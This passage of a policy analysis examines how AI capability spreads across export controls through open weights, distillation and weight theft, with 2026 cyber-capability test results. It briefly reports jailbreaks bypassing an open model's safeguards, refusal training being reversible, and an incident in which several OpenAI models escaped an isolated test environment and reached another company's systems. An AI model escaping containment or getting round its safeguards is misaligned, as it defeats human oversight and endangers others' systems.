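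**Local hosting** helps only if the ally controls the weights. If Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its own servers in Frankfurt, an order like the one in June would still apply to every German user. An ally with a copy in its own data centre could keep the model running, but would break American law if Washington had withdrawn permission. Developers are also unlikely to hand over the weights, which are their most valuable property. The most realistic version is a copy in a secure government facility, with cleared staff, for defence and critical infrastructure. Britain and Australia already have, or are building, suitable classified clouds. The ally would need a new copy for each new model, and Washington could refuse each time.

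Open weights offer the firmest protection against a shut-off. Allies can start using them now, and the White House framework explicitly exempts released open models. But allies need enough chips to run the model, and they have to decide whether to trust a Chinese developer's work in sensitive systems. American policy could also make open models harder to use. According to Axios, the Trump administration has considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.

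**Pooled compute** is the slowest and most expensive option. If the EU and its member states combined their shares of one planned gigafactory, they would have about 34,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of peak speed, they would take 86 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2025 rule began to treat a model as sensitive. Several sites together could do it much faster. Europe would also need the researchers, the data and the willingness to train a new model each generation, and it would still depend on American chips.

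Most allies should arrange backup suppliers and open models now, while pressing Washington for notice and published criteria. Shared computing is worth building for research and other reasons, but a government that wants protection from a shut-off next year cannot wait for it.

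## Capability that crosses every boundary: open weights, distillation and theft

Keeping chips out of a country doesn't necessarily keep out the models trained on them. Training a leading model takes a large cluster weeks or months, but the result is a file of weights that fits on a hard drive, and anyone with an account can get answers from the running model. People in a restricted country can download weights that a developer has published, train their own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal weights that a developer meant to keep private.

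### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the whole model for almost nothing and without being vetted. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later released its weights under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own machines. American law has never prohibited this kind of release, and even the 2025 control on model weights exempted open models.

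*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Because publication cannot be undone, open weights also appeal to allies that fear the United States might cut off their access.

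The supply of new open models is less certain. The best ones are Chinese, and in July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* adds that some Chinese developers have begun to keep models closed to make money. A government that relies on Chinese weights could keep using the models it has but might never get newer ones.

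### The joint test of Kimi K3

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

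| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 was still the strongest open model tested. It scored 32% on ExploitBench overall. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had led the open models in June, scored 24% and reached only step 11 on the network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

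The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would get less help from those models, so the practical gap for an attacker is smaller than the table suggests. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It was built with a way through, and the testers gave the model its initial access. Kimi K3's one success therefore shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network, but not that it could break into a bank. Its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wide.

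Newer open models have done better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits from the comparison.

UK AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Less than five months after the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, anyone could download a model that roughly matched it on those tests.

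### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

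Open models have not caught up steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026.

Open models are further behind at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In July UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

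All of these figures probably understate how far open models trail the real frontier. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Index scores may also overstate open models' abilities. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, the tasks that the closed ones did best.

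### Chips for a million users

Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s just to hold its weights. A public service needs more, depending on how much text its users generate. Very large models usually use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which is a word or part of one. If a model uses 50 billion weights at about two operations each, a token takes 100 billion operations. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At 10% of peak speed, it produces:

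1,979 trillion × 0.1 ÷ 100 billion ≈ 2,000 tokens a second

A million users would then need, on average:

- about 58 H100s if each of them chats with the model and uses 10,000 tokens a day
- about 5,800 H100s if each of them runs AI agents that use a million tokens a day

The provider would need perhaps two or three times as many chips for busy hours, and the figures depend heavily on the model. But the hundredfold difference comes from how much the two groups of users use it. The 758 H100s that a foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies without triggering the November 2026 rule could serve about 13 million of the chat users or 130,000 of the agent users. Limits on chips therefore have little effect on a chatbot but greatly restrict a company that wants to put agents in every office.

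Chip-export rules do almost nothing against one skilled attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users. It did this for six recent versions, using about $1,000 of computing each time. A full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost UK AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A licensing system designed for clusters of thousands of chips won't detect a customer who spends that little.

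### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, only a model's answers cross the boundary. A developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions, discards the poor answers and trains a weaker model (the student) on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

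Answers are cheap. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of output for Claude Opus 4.5, so ten billion tokens would have cost $250,000. Training on them is cheap too. It takes roughly six operations per weight in use for each token, so for a student that uses 50 billion weights:

6 × 50 billion × 10 billion = 3 × 10²¹ operations

At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s could complete one such distillation run in under three hours. The same chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2025 rule began treating a model as sensitive. Real projects take far longer than three hours because developers repeat the process many times and also train the student model on its own attempts. Even so, a limit that rules out training a frontier model from scratch still allows plenty of distillation.

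The student must already be a capable model, so someone has paid for its original training. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

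An American company can close a suspicious account, which stops further answers but does not recover those it has already sent.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It says the companies spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries so that no single American company would see the whole pattern. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

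China rejected the accusations the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported. Its embassy had already called a similar White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were milder in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is not in itself illegal. Prominent US companies also build products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, although the developers of those models chose to publish the weights.

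People disagree more about how far distillation explains China's progress. The three agencies call it the "core" of the companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes a middle view from Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who called distillation "part of the reason" for Chinese models' rapid progress.

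Distillation probably helped the Chinese companies a good deal, since they would hardly have gone to such trouble for answers of little use. But the public evidence does not establish that it was "the main reason" for their progress. Businesses in many other countries can buy the same answers, and very few have built anything close to Kimi K3, though some may have respected the terms of use. American developers also have a commercial interest in the idea that their rivals succeed by copying. The best test would be to cut off the answers and see how much Chinese progress slows, but American companies stepped up their efforts to block distillation at almost the same time as BIS restricted rented chips, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

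### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets frontier capability months before an open model matches it, and might get a model that its developer has not released. The thief can also keep generating answers to train other models on, because there is no account for the developer to close. Mahmood told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to take American AI, including traditional espionage and distillation.

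The cost of a theft depends on how well the developer guards the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop:

1. an amateur
2. a professional hacker looking for easy targets
3. a criminal syndicate or an insider
4. a routine operation by one of the most capable state hacking agencies
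5. a top-priority operation by one of those agencies

At the time, RAND considered the fifth level out of reach without help from national security agencies, even for a company willing to pay for it. The levels predate AI that can do much of an attacker's work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding agent for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that only a few of the intrusions succeeded. But a group that can attack 30 targets with a small staff doesn't need a high success rate.

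Developers publish little about their defences, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which of RAND's security levels any of them meets today. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop most attackers, but explicitly not states that specifically target the company, which places it below RAND's fourth level. Anthropic may have improved its defences since then.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody stole weights in that incident, and containing a model is a different task from keeping out spies. But OpenAI was wrong about how its own network connected to the outside, and a company needs to know that to do either task.

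The best-known leaks have come from people the developer had trusted. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared for early access. American prosecutors also charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with passing AI secrets to two Chinese companies, but that case concerned the design of Google's AI computers, not a model.

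A thief still needs chips, and engineers who can run the model without its developer's software. By the arithmetic above, a few hundred H100s would be plenty for an intelligence agency's own staff. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk exposing itself, so the model is more likely to go to someone who would use it in secret. The developer cannot recall the stolen file and may not know that it was copied.

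### Does diffusion make chip controls pointless?

In June 2026, a month before Kimi K3, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that freely available models had made it futile to restrict closed ones. A reader who accepts that argument could easily conclude that chip controls are futile too, since their purpose is to limit what outsiders can do with AI.

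The Firefox experiments support that view, since they show that small-scale misuse is delayed only briefly and that its cost afterwards is trivial. The gap between Chinese and American models has also stayed narrow, even though China has received only about a seventh as much compute as the United States since 2022. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut its lag from 95 days to 64 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training Kimi K3 further rather than starting again. If compute mattered as much as the controls assume, a sevenfold disadvantage should have set Chinese developers back by more than a few months.

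One reply is that the controls leaked. Chinese developers trained these models partly on smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so their results show what they could do under loose limits. Moonshot, which relies on rented chips, expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses them all. Because Moonshot publishes its weights, people who download its models would also wait longer for new ones. Open models cross the boundary freely, but someone first has to train them on a cluster.

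Research also needs compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's compute spending the year before went to research and development, and that the final training of its released models was only a small part. A laboratory that downloads Kimi K3 gets the results of Moonshot's experiments but not the compute to run its own, so it can follow the frontier but will struggle to advance it. A three-month lag also matters more when AI is improving quickly. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the six-to-seven-month gap in October amounted to 11 points. That is more than the 8 points between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen.

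On balance, the diffusion argument holds for individual skills but not for scale. Chip controls cannot stop a determined group from having most of the abilities of today's best public model by next summer. But they can affect how many people in a country use such a model at once, how many experiments the country's laboratories run, and how soon the next open model appears.

Even a delay of a few months is useful if someone uses the time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models arrived. The foreign organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 in June, or never got it, had less time to prepare.
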